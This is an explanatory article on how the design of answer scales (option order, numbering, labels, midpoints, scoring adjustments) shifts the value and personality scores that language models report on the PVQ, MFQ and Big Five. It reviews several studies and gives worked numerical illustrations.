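# How the design of the answer scale changes the value scores language models report

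## What value questionnaires ask and how the answer scale enters the score

A value questionnaire is a list of short statements about what matters in life, or about what makes an act right or wrong. The respondent answers each statement by picking from a fixed set of options, such as "not like me" or "slightly agree", and a researcher converts the answers to numbers and adds or averages them. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They read the resulting numbers as the model's value profile, which is the pattern of its scores across all the values the questionnaire measures, including how those values rank.

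The answer scale is the set of options a respondent chooses from. Its designer decides how many options to offer, which words and numbers to attach to them, which option comes first, and whether to include a neutral option. Survey researchers have studied for decades how these decisions affect people's answers. Yan, Keusch and He (2018), in *The Impact of Question and Scale Characteristics on Scale Direction Effects*, list the number of points, the numeric labels and the verbal labels as separate design features, each with its own literature. When the respondent is a language model, the scale is a few lines in the prompt. Researchers can rewrite those lines without changing the statements about values, so if the model's value profile changes as a result, it partly reflects the design of the scale.

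### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure the basic values in his theory of human motivation. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes ten of them, including benevolence, power, tradition and hedonism, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as concern for other people's welfare and dominance over them, conflict. A later refinement divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

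Respondents read short portraits of other people and judge how similar each person is to themselves. One portrait for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time". The questionnaire comes in versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits, the longest of which is called the PVQ-RR. The shorter versions save time but are less precise. Schwartz reports an average internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items for one value rise and fall together) of 0.57 for the 21-item version, 0.64 for the 40-item version and 0.77 for the PVQ-RR, all scored for the same ten values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and got reliable scores for 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups.

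Each portrait comes with six options. The *twenty item values inventory (TwIVI)*, a short form derived from the PVQ, numbers them from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me" (the table below lists all six). Schwartz deliberately included four options that affirm likeness and only two that deny it, because pretests had shown that people use the "like me" side more often and the extra options let them make finer distinctions there.

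On the PVQ's lopsided scale from 1 to 6, the arithmetic middle of 3.5 falls between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", which both affirm likeness. The border between unlike and like is at 2.5. A model with a mean of 3.5 on tradition has therefore mildly endorsed tradition rather than shown indifference to it.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct intuitive concerns. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), usually called the MFQ-30, covers five: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. It has two parts with different answer scales. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, for example "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second, they agree or disagree with statements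 such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society". The form has 32 items because it includes two, one of them about whether someone was good at math, that serve only to catch inattentive respondents.

The respondent scores it by adding up the six answers for each foundation, giving totals between 0 and 30. For comparison, the form lists the average totals of politically moderate Americans: 20.2 for harm, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Fairness is only 0.3 points above harm, and authority only 0.5 above loyalty. If a change of scale raised the harm answers by a tenth of a step per item and left the fairness answers unchanged, the harm total would rise by 0.6 and become the highest.

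Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), replaced the questionnaire with the MFQ-2, which has 36 new items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. One proportionality item reads "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute". They also dropped both old answer formats. The relevance ratings had lowered internal consistency and confused some researchers, and survey specialists they consulted had pointed to problems with agree–disagree options. In the MFQ-2, respondents instead choose one of five options for how well a statement describes them, and a foundation's score is the average of its six items.

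| Place on the scale | PVQ | MFQ-30, relevance part | MFQ-30, agreement part | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1: not like me at all | 0: not at all relevant | 0: strongly disagree | 1: does not describe me at all |
| Second | 2: not like me | 1: not very relevant | 1: moderately disagree | 2: slightly describes me |
| Third | 3: a little like me | 2: slightly relevant | 2: slightly disagree | 3: moderately describes me |
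| Fourth | 4: somewhat like me (Schwartz: moderately like me) | 3: somewhat relevant | 3: slightly agree | 4: describes me fairly well |
| Fifth | 5: like me | 4: very relevant | 4: moderately agree | 5: describes me extremely well |
| Sixth | 6: very much like me | 5: extremely relevant | 5: strongly agree | (none) |
| Arithmetic middle | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

None of these scales has a neutral midpoint, meaning a middle option that expresses no leaning. The agreement part of the MFQ-30 comes closest. Its arithmetic middle means indifference, but it has three options on each side and none in the middle, so respondents have to pick a side. The MFQ-2 has a middle option, "moderately describes me", but that expresses a moderate degree of agreement. Someone who has no view on whether everyone should earn the same could not truthfully choose it. The closest fit is probably the lowest option,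 which people who reject the idea outright would also choose.

### Getting an answer out of a model

A person fills in the questionnaire once, but a language model may answer the same item differently on each attempt because it draws its words from a probability distribution. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the model's answer.

Most of these studies put their questions to a model many times. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, put all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into one prompt and ran it 300 times for each model. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and PaLM the MFQ-30 one item at a time, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They asked each item 50 times and kept the majority answer. Their prompt included an example item with a rating filled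 in, and they varied that rating across all the possible values because it might pull the model's answer towards it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used new items about model behaviour instead of a human questionnaire, asked each one 30 times in separate conversations, and took the mean.

Scoring a model by its majority answer instead of its mean hides most small effects of the answer scale and greatly enlarges a few of them. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 4 on 26 of 50 attempts and 3 on the other 24, so its mean is 3.52 and its majority answer is 4. If a new scale changes two of the 4s to 3s, the mean drops only to 3.48, but the majority answer drops to 3.

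The alternative to repeated asking is to read the probabilities directly. Before a model produces its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Some providers release the logarithms of these probabilities. If ℓₖ is the log-probability of the token for option k, the expected score is

s = Σₖ k · pₖ, where pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The fraction rescales the probabilities of the permitted options so that they sum to 1, and the sum weights each option's number by its rescaled probability. Only seven of the 25 models that Contreras studied exposed the necessary probabilities. For those seven, the expected scores correlated with the 30-run means at 0.999 on average. The choice between the two methods should therefore matter little, although the check used Contreras's own five-option items and a correlation would not reveal a constant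 offset. The k in the formula has to be the option's score, which matches the number printed beside the option only when a higher number means more of the value.

### Recoding, normalising and centring

Suppose a researcher flips the numbers on the PVQ, so that 1 now means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". The answers need recoding before anyone can compare them with answers on the original scale. If the scale runs from a to b and the answer is r, the recoded answer is

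r′ = a + b − r.

Recoding changes an answer r to 7 − r on a scale from 1 to 6, so a 2 becomes a 5. On the MFQ-30's scale from 0 to 5, it changes r to 5 − r. Recoding is correct only when the meaning of the numbers has been reversed. If a researcher lists the options in the opposite order but keeps each number with its original words, recoding would wrongly reverse the profile.

Scales of different length need a second adjustment. An average of 4 is high on a five-option scale and unremarkable on one with ten. Normalising maps every scale onto the range from 0 to 1:

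z = (r − a) / (b − a).

A 4 on the PVQ becomes 0.6, and a 4 on the MFQ-2 becomes 0.75. These scores depend on using the correct low end of the scale, a. Rozen and colleagues number the PVQ's six options from 1. Schwartz's comparison table gives the low end as 0, but a scale from 0 to 6 in steps of one would have seven options. If a were set to 0 by mistake, a model that answered "not like me at all" to every item would score 0.17 instead of 0.

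Normalising aligns the ends of two scales and assumes equal steps in between, but it does not align the meanings of their options. A z of 0.5 means mild likeness on the PVQ, a moderate degree on the MFQ-2 and exact indifference in the agreement part of the MFQ-30. The same normalised score therefore means different things on these instruments, and the same problem arises within one instrument when someone rewords its options.

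The third adjustment, centring, is specific to the PVQ tradition. The raw score for a value is the average of the answers to its items. Subtracting the same respondent's average over all items gives the centred score:

centred score = raw score − average of all the respondent's answers.

A model that averages 5.0 on benevolence and 4.2 over the whole questionnaire has a centred benevolence score of +0.8. Schwartz uses relative scores because, he argues, behaviour reflects trade-offs between values, so how much a person cares about benevolence compared with other values predicts their behaviour. Rozen and colleagues also centre the scores, subtracting the average within each conversation before they rank the values and compare the ranking with the human one.

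Critics object to centring because some people may really care more about everything, and centring discards that information. Borg and Bardi, who discuss the case for centred and raw value ratings, point to a long argument over whether a respondent's overall average reflects "substance" or "style". In support of centring, they cite work on personality ratings from people with little formal education, where the expected five-factor structure appeared clearly after the researchers subtracted each person's mean, but not in the raw data. The scoring manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) accordingly separates the analyses that should use centring from those that should not.

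The dispute is easier to settle for experiments on the answer scale. When the same model takes the same questionnaire twice and only the scale differs, a systematic difference between its two overall averages comes from the scale, and removing it loses nothing of substance. Centring removes this difference by subtracting one number from every value's score, so it never changes the rank order of the values and cannot correct the order of two values that a change of scale has swapped.

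The MFQ has no such step in its standard scoring. Scores on the MFQ-30 form are plain sums of the answers, and Atari and colleagues prescribe plain averages for the MFQ-2. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, also used plain averages when giving the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages. Anything that raises all the answers therefore raises the scores as well.

### What follows from having no reverse-keyed items

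Many psychological questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score for the trait. These items guard against agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which 60% of human respondents agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its negation.

The PVQ and both versions of the MFQ lack this protection. On the MFQ-30 form, the respondent copies the answers into a grid and adds them up without reversing any. The MFQ-2 key averages the answers as they stand. Some MFQ-2 items concern vices, such as the one about feeling good when cheaters get caught and punished, but agreement still counts in favour of the foundation. Schwartz describes the PVQ portraits as depicting people for whom a value is important, so a higher likeness rating always raises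 the score. The scoring instructions for two short forms derived from the PVQ, the *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*, state, "There is no reverse scoring."

Suppose a respondent answers every item half a step too high. On a scale with three ordinary and three reverse-keyed items, the error cancels because the ordinary items raise the average and the reversed ones lower it by the same amount. On the PVQ or the MFQ, every value score rises by half a step. Centring removes the error from the PVQ scores as long as it is equally large for every value, but the error stays in the MFQ scores.

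Contreras, reviewing earlier work, reports that Dorner and colleagues gave a personality inventory to three language models in 2023 and found that the models endorsed ordinary and reverse-keyed items at once, by as much as 1.5 scale points. Dorner and colleagues could see this because the inventory had both kinds of item. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so a model that did the same there would appear to hold every value strongly. Contreras therefore keyed about half of the 240 rating items in reverse and scored those as 6 minus the answer.

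Reverse-keyed items can also cause problems. Schrum and colleagues cite evidence that a negatively worded statement is often not the true opposite of the positive one, so mixing the two can make it less clear what the questionnaire measures. They recommend neither including reverse-keyed items nor leaving them out. The PVQ and the MFQ have none, so researchers who use these questionnaires on language models have to look for agreement bias in other ways, such as changing the answer scale.

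### The design choices, and two meanings of "reversal"

Scale length is the number of answer options, excluding any "don't know". Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine options for human respondents, because scales with four or fewer are less reliable and the gains from adding options diminish beyond ten. The argument against long scales rests partly on the mental effort they demand of tired people, and it is an open question how far this applies to language models.

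Verbal anchors are the words attached to the options, and numeric labels are the numbers. The two can vary independently. The original PVQ form has words for every point, but the basic prompt that Rozen and colleagues print has words only for 1 and 6 and leaves 2 to 5 as bare numbers. This removes the lopsidedness that Schwartz built into the scale. The prompt doesn't show that 3 means "a little like me", so a respondent with no leaning could reasonably choose 3 or 4. A mean of 3.5 from this prompt may not indicate the same thing as a mean of 3.5 from people who saw all six phrases.

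A scale has a neutral midpoint only if it has an odd number of options and the middle one is worded neutrally. Contreras's scale has one, "Neither Agree nor Disagree". The MFQ-2 also has an odd number of options, but its middle option is not neutral. With human respondents, the argument for offering a midpoint is that some people have no opinion and would otherwise have to invent one. The argument against is that it lets people avoid thinking about the question. Schrum and colleagues repeat the advice to offer a midpoint on obscure topics and omit it on controversial ones, where respondents worry about how they look. Adding a midpoint to an existing scale also adds an option, so an experiment that compares six options with seven changes both the number of options and whether there is a midpoint.

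Listing order is the order in which the options appear in the prompt. Numbering direction is whether the high number stands for more or for less of the quality in question. The two are easy to confuse, since studies use the word "reversal" for both. Yan and colleagues call a scale "reversed" when the list runs from low to high instead of from high to low. Elsewhere the word refers to a swap of the numbers, or to both changes together. The four possible PVQ prompts look like this:

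| Prompt | First line | Last line | Recode? | A habit of choosing the last line yields | A habit of choosing the number 6 yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1: not like me at all | 6: very much like me | no | very much like me | very much like me |
| Listing order reversed | 6: very much like me | 1: not like me at all | no | not like me at all | very much like me |
| Numbering direction reversed | 6: not like me at all | 1: very much like me | yes | very much like me | not like me at all |
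| Both reversed | 1: very much like me | 6: not like me at all | yes | not like me at all | not like me at all |

In the original prompt, a model that favours the last line, a model that favours high numbers and a model that agrees with everything all answer "very much like me". Reversing only the listing order exposes a preference for a place in the list, which researchers call position bias (primacy when it favours the first option, recency when it favours the last). Reversing only the numbering exposes a preference for a number. A model with agreement bias gives the same answer in all four rows. The fourth prompt is probably the most natural to write, since it keeps the numbers running from 1 to 6 down the page and reverses only the words. It is also the least informative, because if scores change between the first prompt and the fourth, either the place of the options or their numbers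 may be responsible.

### Two illustrations with invented numbers

The first concerns neutral answers. Take a scale with an odd number of options and a neutral midpoint, and a model that chooses the midpoint for some item. Its normalised score is 0.5. Now remove the midpoint. On a symmetrical scale with six options the available scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the answer has to move by at least 0.1, up or down. With four options the scores are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1, and it has to move by at least 0.167. In general, for an even number n of options, the smallest possible move is

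1 / (2(n − 1)).

This displacement occurs even if the model's leaning has not changed. When a study finds that answers shift between odd and even scales, part of the shift is arithmetic, and that part is larger on shorter scales. Over many items, the moves may cancel out if half go up and half go down, but if they all go up, the average rises by the full 0.1 or 0.167. A shift in the average therefore shows which way a model leans when it has to pick a side, and only the part of the shift beyond these minimums needs further explanation.

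The second illustration concerns position bias. On a scale from 1 to 6, let a share q of the answers go to the last option in the list whatever the item says, while the remaining answers follow the content. If c is the score that the content alone would produce, then

raw score = (1 − q) · c + q · (number of the last option).

If value A has a content score of 4.5, value B has a content score of 4.0, and q is 0.2 for both, then A scores 4.8 and B scores 4.4 when the list ends on 6. If the researcher reverses the list so that it ends on 1, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.4. Both raw scores drop by a full point, but A stays ahead by 0.4 in either order, slightly less than the true gap of 0.5. Centring the scores removes the drop.

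Now let the bias differ between the values, with q at 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B.

| | Value A | Value B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content score | 4.5 | 4.0 | A |
| Same bias (q = 0.2), list ends on 6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | A |
| Same bias (q = 0.2), list ends on 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | A |
| Unequal bias (0.1 and 0.5), list ends on 6 | 4.65 | 5.0 | B |
| Unequal bias (0.1 and 0.5), list ends on 1 | 4.15 | 2.5 | A |

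Reversing the order of the list reverses the rank order of the values, and centring the scores cannot restore it. Centring only removes a bias that shifts every score equally, and this bias changes the profile by shifting some scores more than others.

Which of the two distorts the results more depends on how a researcher uses the scores. Rozen and colleagues compare rank orders, which a shift in level doesn't change. Abdulhai and colleagues measure how far a model is from various human groups by adding up the absolute differences on the five foundations. Raising every answer by half a step adds 3 points to each foundation's total on the MFQ-30 and can change the summed distance by as much as 15, enough to make a model look closer to a different political group even though its profile is the same.

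Respondents probably rely on an option's position most when the statement itself gives them little to go on, and statements differ in that respect, so an uneven bias seems realistic. Evidence from people is consistent with this. Yan and colleagues analysed 628 questions from American election surveys in which a random half of the respondents saw the options in the opposite order. On average, 46.0% of respondents chose from the first half of the list in its usual order, and 43.5% chose those same options when they came last. This average effect was small, but it varied between questions. About a quarter of the questions showed a statistically significant effect of direction, and for 12 questions the later options gained. Scales with five or six points showed the effect about twice as often as scales with three or four. These were political questions put to humans, so the figures do not show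 how large the bias is in a language model answering the PVQ.

A common precaution is to run the questionnaire with the answer scale in both orders and average the results. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this with the PVQ. In the illustration, the average is (1 − q) · c + 3.5q, which pulls each value towards 3.5 by an amount that depends on its own q. With the unequal biases above, A averages 4.4 and B 3.75. A correctly ranks above B again, but the gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.65. With a q of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, the averages would be 3.7 and 3.95, and B would wrongly rank above A. The difference between the two separate scores equals 5q, so a researcher who keeps both, not just their average, can work out q for each value and, if the bias really has this simple form, solve for c.

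## The Portrait Values Questionnaire with its answers listed in both orders

One research group has given models the PVQ with its answers in both orders, in two versions of the same paper. In the first version, *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. They paired each of three sets of instructions with two lists of options, one starting at "very much like me" and the other at "not like me at all", for six prompts per portrait. The revised version, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, covers eight models with publicly available weights, from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. It uses one set of instructions for each questionnaire, so the two prompts for each portrait differ only in the order of the answers.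 Both versions also include two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

The options carry no numbers. A model must reply with only one of the six phrases, which the researchers later score from 1 to 6, so numbering direction plays no part and no answers need recoding. In the revised paper, the researchers also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's replies, to zero. The model then gives its most probable reply every time, so one run in each order is enough. This yields 80 answers per model on the PVQ-40, two for each portrait. If the two answers to a portrait differ, the order is almost certainly the reason, although rare numerical glitches can also change the answer when two replies are nearly equally probable.

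### Recovering the effect of order from the averages

The paper's tables average the results from the two orders, and the separate results are only in the raw data files. The tables therefore don't show whether a model favours the top or bottom of the list, but simple arithmetic shows that the order affected many of the scores.

Qwen2.5-72B averages 5.625 on benevolence. Four portraits measure benevolence, and each was answered once in each order, so the eight answers add up to 45. Because 45 is odd, the two orders can't have had equal totals. One must have totaled at least 23, an average of 5.75, and the other at most 22, an average of 5.5. The same model averages 5.67 on universalism, the value that concerns the welfare of all people and of nature. If its universalism score was the same in both orders, benevolence ranked above universalism in one order and below it in the other. The averaged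 profile shows only that universalism is ahead by 0.04.

The table below applies the same check to all ten values, assuming that every portrait got a valid answer in both orders. A score of exactly 1 or 6 is possible only if all the answers were the same.

| Model | Highest average | Lowest average | Values whose score must differ between orders | Values certain to be the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
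| Qwen2.5-7B | universalism, 2.67 | power, 1.00 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | self-direction, 5.75 | power, 1.50 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | five values at 6.00 | power, 3.17 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | benevolence and self-direction, 6.00 | power, 1.00 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma3-4B | benevolence, 4.88 | power, 3.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma3-27B | self-direction, 5.75 | power, 2.50 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | benevolence, 4.00 | power, 2.00 | 4 | 0 |
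| GPT-OSS-120B | benevolence, 4.75 | stimulation, 1.33 | 5 | 0 |

At least 32 of the 80 scores changed with the order, and nine did not. The other 39 have even totals, which can occur with or without a change, so the true count is probably well above 32. An odd total implies a change of at least a sixth of a step for universalism, which has six portraits, and at least a third of a step for values with three.

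For a few values, the paper's other figures narrow this down. It reports how much the averaged answers vary among the portraits for each value, and for Qwen2.5-72B the three power portraits don't vary at all. Each must therefore average 1.5, which means the model answered "not like me at all" in one order and "not like me" in the other. The same thing happened with power and hedonism in GPT-OSS-120B, and with hedonism and tradition in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma3-4B, all three hedonism portraits average 4.5, so those answers changed too. If the three power answers in Qwen2.5-72B all moved in the same direction, its power score was 1 in one order and 2 in the other. If one moved in the opposite direction from the other two, the scores were 1.33 and 1.67.

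Even a shift of a full step would preserve the main contrast in this model's profile, since power is about four points below benevolence. The model rejected the power portraits in both orders, and the order only affected which of two adjacent degrees of rejection it chose. A shift could change the ranking of values with similar scores, which often occur at the top of these profiles.

Averaging a model's answers across the two orders evens out the effect of answer order but hides the size of that effect, since an average of 4 can come from two answers of 4 or from a 2 and a 6.

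### Habits that survive the reversal

For the first version of the paper, Choi and colleagues also tried two smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but left them out of the analysis because they answered "somewhat like me" to almost every item. That answer is third in the list that starts with "very much like me" and fourth in the reversed list. A model that always picked the third line would have switched to "a little like me" when the list was reversed. The two Llama models gave the same answer in both orders, so reversing the list could not have corrected their scores. They would have scored about 4 on every value, which on Schwartz's lopsided scale amounts to a mild endorsement of power, tradition and every other value.

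Excluding these models was reasonable because a flat profile has no rank order to compare. But the published averages therefore omit the models for which the answer format failed most visibly.

Agreement bias is harder to detect in the PVQ because it has no reverse-keyed items. The Big Five questionnaires do have them. On the ten-item version (BFI-10), items for the same trait should correlate positively across the ten models after scoring, but the correlation was −0.23 for extraversion and −0.37 for neuroticism. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models treated agreement with any statement about a trait as a sign of having it, even when the statement described the opposite, such as being reserved. They present this as speculation, and two items per trait and ten models can't support much more. On the 44-item version, both correlations were positive, at about 0.2. If they are right, though,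 the same tendency would raise PVQ scores in both listing orders, and averaging the orders would not remove the increase.

### How far profiles move when the scale stays the same

The revised paper used the same six answer phrases, in both orders, for the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, so the effect of the answer scale can be judged against the effect of changing the items. The rank orders of the ten values on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.94 for Gemma3-27B and 0.43 for GPT-OSS-20B.

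The researchers also rewrote all 40 portraits to name the value less openly. The portrait about wanting to be rich, for example, became one about a growing bank balance and a watch most people can't afford. The rankings before and after the rewriting correlated at 0.72 on average. A change of answer scale that leaves the rankings correlated at 0.9 would therefore alter them less than this rewriting did.

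It is doubtful that two of the eight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, had a value profile to distort. Choi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in a model's answers depends on which value a portrait measures, then repeated the calculation with the value labels shuffled at random. Values accounted for 72% of the variation in Qwen2.5-72B's answers, compared with an average of 23% after shuffling. They accounted for 20% in GPT-OSS-20B's answers, slightly less than the 23% expected from shuffling. The 34% for Qwen3-30B was also within the range that chance could plausibly produce. Averaging the two orders still gives such a model ten scores and a ranking, even though its answers to portraits of the same value have little in common.

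In the revised paper, the researchers gave four models the PVQ-40 a second time with numbered options and scored it from the probabilities the models assigned to the numbers, again averaging both orders. The resulting profiles correlated with those from the written phrases at 0.98 for Gemma3-27B, 0.88 for Gemma3-4B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen3-30B. Besides numbering the options, the second procedure replaced the chosen reply with an average over probabilities and left out the formatting that normally marks the prompt as a chat message.

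Ties probably also lowered the figure for Qwen3-30B. When it answered in phrases, five of its ten values had the maximum score of 6.00, so they could not be ranked against each other. An average over probabilities rarely produces exact ties and would have ranked them. These correlations show that the answer procedure as a whole can rearrange a PVQ profile, but not how much of the change comes from putting numbers beside the words.

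### Consistency on an unchanged scale

The first version of the paper compares the PVQ with Value Portrait, a benchmark that Han and colleagues published in 2025. Its items show a model a real request for advice or information together with a possible reply, and ask how similar the reply is to the model's own thoughts. Its answer options are the six PVQ phrases. Han and colleagues also used three sets of instructions with the options in both orders, as Choi and colleagues did for the PVQ.

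Scores on the PVQ-40 differed from those on Value Portrait by 0.74 points on average. Both used the same answer scale, so the scale can't account for this difference. It helps to consider the level of the scores separately from their order. GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.83 points on average, yet its two rankings of the values correlated at 0.91. GPT-4.1-nano's scores differed by a similar average of 0.79 points, but its rankings correlated at −0.08.

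The ten models also looked more consistent on the PVQ-40, where answers to items for the same value correlated at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.22 on Value Portrait. Choi and colleagues think that the models recognise what the PVQ is measuring and give the expected answer. When asked to name the value behind each item, the models were right 89% of the time on the PVQ-40 and 20% of the time on Value Portrait. Tradition was the hardest PVQ value to recognise, at 55%, and its items were among the less consistent. Stimulation doesn't fit this explanation, since the models recognised it every time but still answered its items inconsistently. The researchers guess that mentions of risk made the models cautious. Answers to different items can still correlate highly when the answer scale shifts them, as long as it shifts them all in the same direction.

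Rozen and colleagues kept the scale fixed and varied the character the model was supposed to adopt. Six models answered the PVQ-RR under five kinds of prompt. One gave only the instructions, while others added a name, an age and occupation, or a short biography. The most successful, which they call the "Value Anchor", told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as protecting the environment from pollution. The researchers ran everything at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and used the male wording of the questionnaire in half of the runs and the female wording in the other half.

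Running a prompt 300 times reduces random variation but leaves the effect of the scale untouched. If an answer consists of the content score c, a constant push from the scale b and a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of N runs is

c + b, with a standard error of σ / √N.

With σ at 0.5 and 300 runs, the standard error is about 0.03, so the average is a very precise estimate of the sum c + b. Close agreement between runs could therefore reflect either stable values or a stable habit of using the scale.

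A fixed scale suits the main question Rozen and colleagues asked, which was whether a model that adopts different characters gives answers that vary as those of different people do, with compatible values rising together and conflicting ones moving apart. Under the Value Anchor prompt, the pattern came close to the human one. A constant bias from the scale can't produce such a pattern, because it is the same in every run. The fixed scale is more of a problem for the basic prompt, where the researchers compare a model's own ranking of the 19 values with the human ranking. A bias that differs between values could change the model's ranking, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal it.

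Other early work on value questionnaires also varied something other than the answer scale. According to Rozen and colleagues, Miotto and colleagues studied the effect of temperature on GPT-3's answers in 2022, and Kovač and colleagues found in 2023 that the values ChatGPT expressed changed markedly with the context. This sensitivity to context weakens any claim that a model has one fixed value profile, but it doesn't show whether a different answer scale would have changed the profile further.

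Choi and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Rozen and colleagues all kept six options with no neutral midpoint. Their results are evidence about the effects of listing order and, less directly, labels, but not about the effect of scale length.

### The early case for stability: 2,500 versions of a personality questionnaire

The broadest early test of answer formats used a personality questionnaire instead of the PVQ. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has five options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders to make 2,500 versions. The labels were Arabic numerals, lowercase or uppercase letters, and lowercase or uppercase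 Roman numerals. The model received 17 to 27 items at a time, in random order, and ran at a temperature of zero.

The first label means strong disagreement in the ascending version and strong agreement in the descending version. Listing order and numbering direction therefore change together, so an effect of "order" in this study could come from either.

Huang and colleagues compare each version of a factor with all its other versions combined. If the k versions are equally common, multiplying this difference by (k − 1)/k gives the version's difference from the overall average. Subtracting one version's result from another's gives the gap between them. The table shows the largest gap for each factor on the scale from 1 to 5.

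| What changed | Number of versions | Largest gap between two versions | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the items | 5 | 0.44 | extraversion |
| Language | 10 | 0.22 | neuroticism |
| Instructions | 5 | 0.21 | openness |
| Option labels | 5 | 0.18 | extraversion |
| Order of the options | 2 | 0.16 | conscientiousness |

Factors with more versions have more chances to produce a large gap, so the lower rows are closer to one another than they look. Rewording the items still stands out. The gap of 0.16 for order is 4% of the scale's range, which would correspond to 0.2 of a step on the PVQ.

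Among the labels, Arabic numerals differed most from the rest. They lowered extraversion by 0.14 and openness by 0.12 compared with the other four kinds, and hardly affected agreeableness. This matters for value questionnaires because they usually use Arabic numerals. The effect is small but varies by trait, so subtracting the same constant from every score can't remove it.

The order effect also differed between traits. With ascending lists, scores for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness were 0.09 to 0.16 lower, and neuroticism was 0.14 higher. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored above 4 on the three traits that fell and below 3 on neuroticism, so all four moved towards the middle of the scale. Extraversion moved 0.04 away from the middle. The averages fit two explanations. The model may have given less extreme answers when the list started with disagreement. Most people would like to score high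 on the first three traits and low on neuroticism, so the model may also have described itself less favourably.

Averages over 2,500 versions can also hide effects that occur only in certain combinations. Huang and colleagues found 77 versions with results far from the main group, and they link nearly all of these to Arabic numerals, descending order, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese. Only 50 of the 2,500 versions have all three features, so at least 27 of the outliers must lack at least one. Still, the pattern suggests that the model may have misread the scale. If a prompt defines 1 as strong agreement but the model follows the more common convention that high numbers mean agreement, recoding reverses its profile. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble connecting the numbers with their descriptions in Arabic and Chinese.

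Huang and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is satisfactorily reliable for GPT-3.5-Turbo, partly because the model's scores varied less across the 2,500 versions than scores vary between people. Its standard deviations for the five traits were between 0.38 and 0.44, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample. The conclusion is fair for that model, but GPT-4-Turbo, which they tested in the same way, compares much less favourably. Its standard deviations ran from 0.72 to 0.87 and exceeded the human figures for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Its scores thus varied about as much across differently worded and formatted versions of one questionnaire as scores vary between people. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4-Turbo as consistent because its results cluster in one region instead of spreading evenly over all possible scores, but this shows only that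 the answers were not random.

Part of the disagreement in this early literature is about scoring. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality changed between three sets of instructions. Huang and colleagues, whose result conflicts with this, attribute the difference to their having averaged the responses while Gupta and colleagues took the most likely one. All of these results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the newer GPT-4-Turbo was less stable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so there is no reason to assume that later models are as stable as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

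The small effects on the Big Five Inventory would also be a poor guide to effects on the PVQ, even for the same model. Sixteen of the inventory's 44 items are reverse-keyed, so a format change that raised every answer by half a step would raise the average scored answer by only 0.14. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items to offset such a shift.

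## Moral questionnaires and their answer formats

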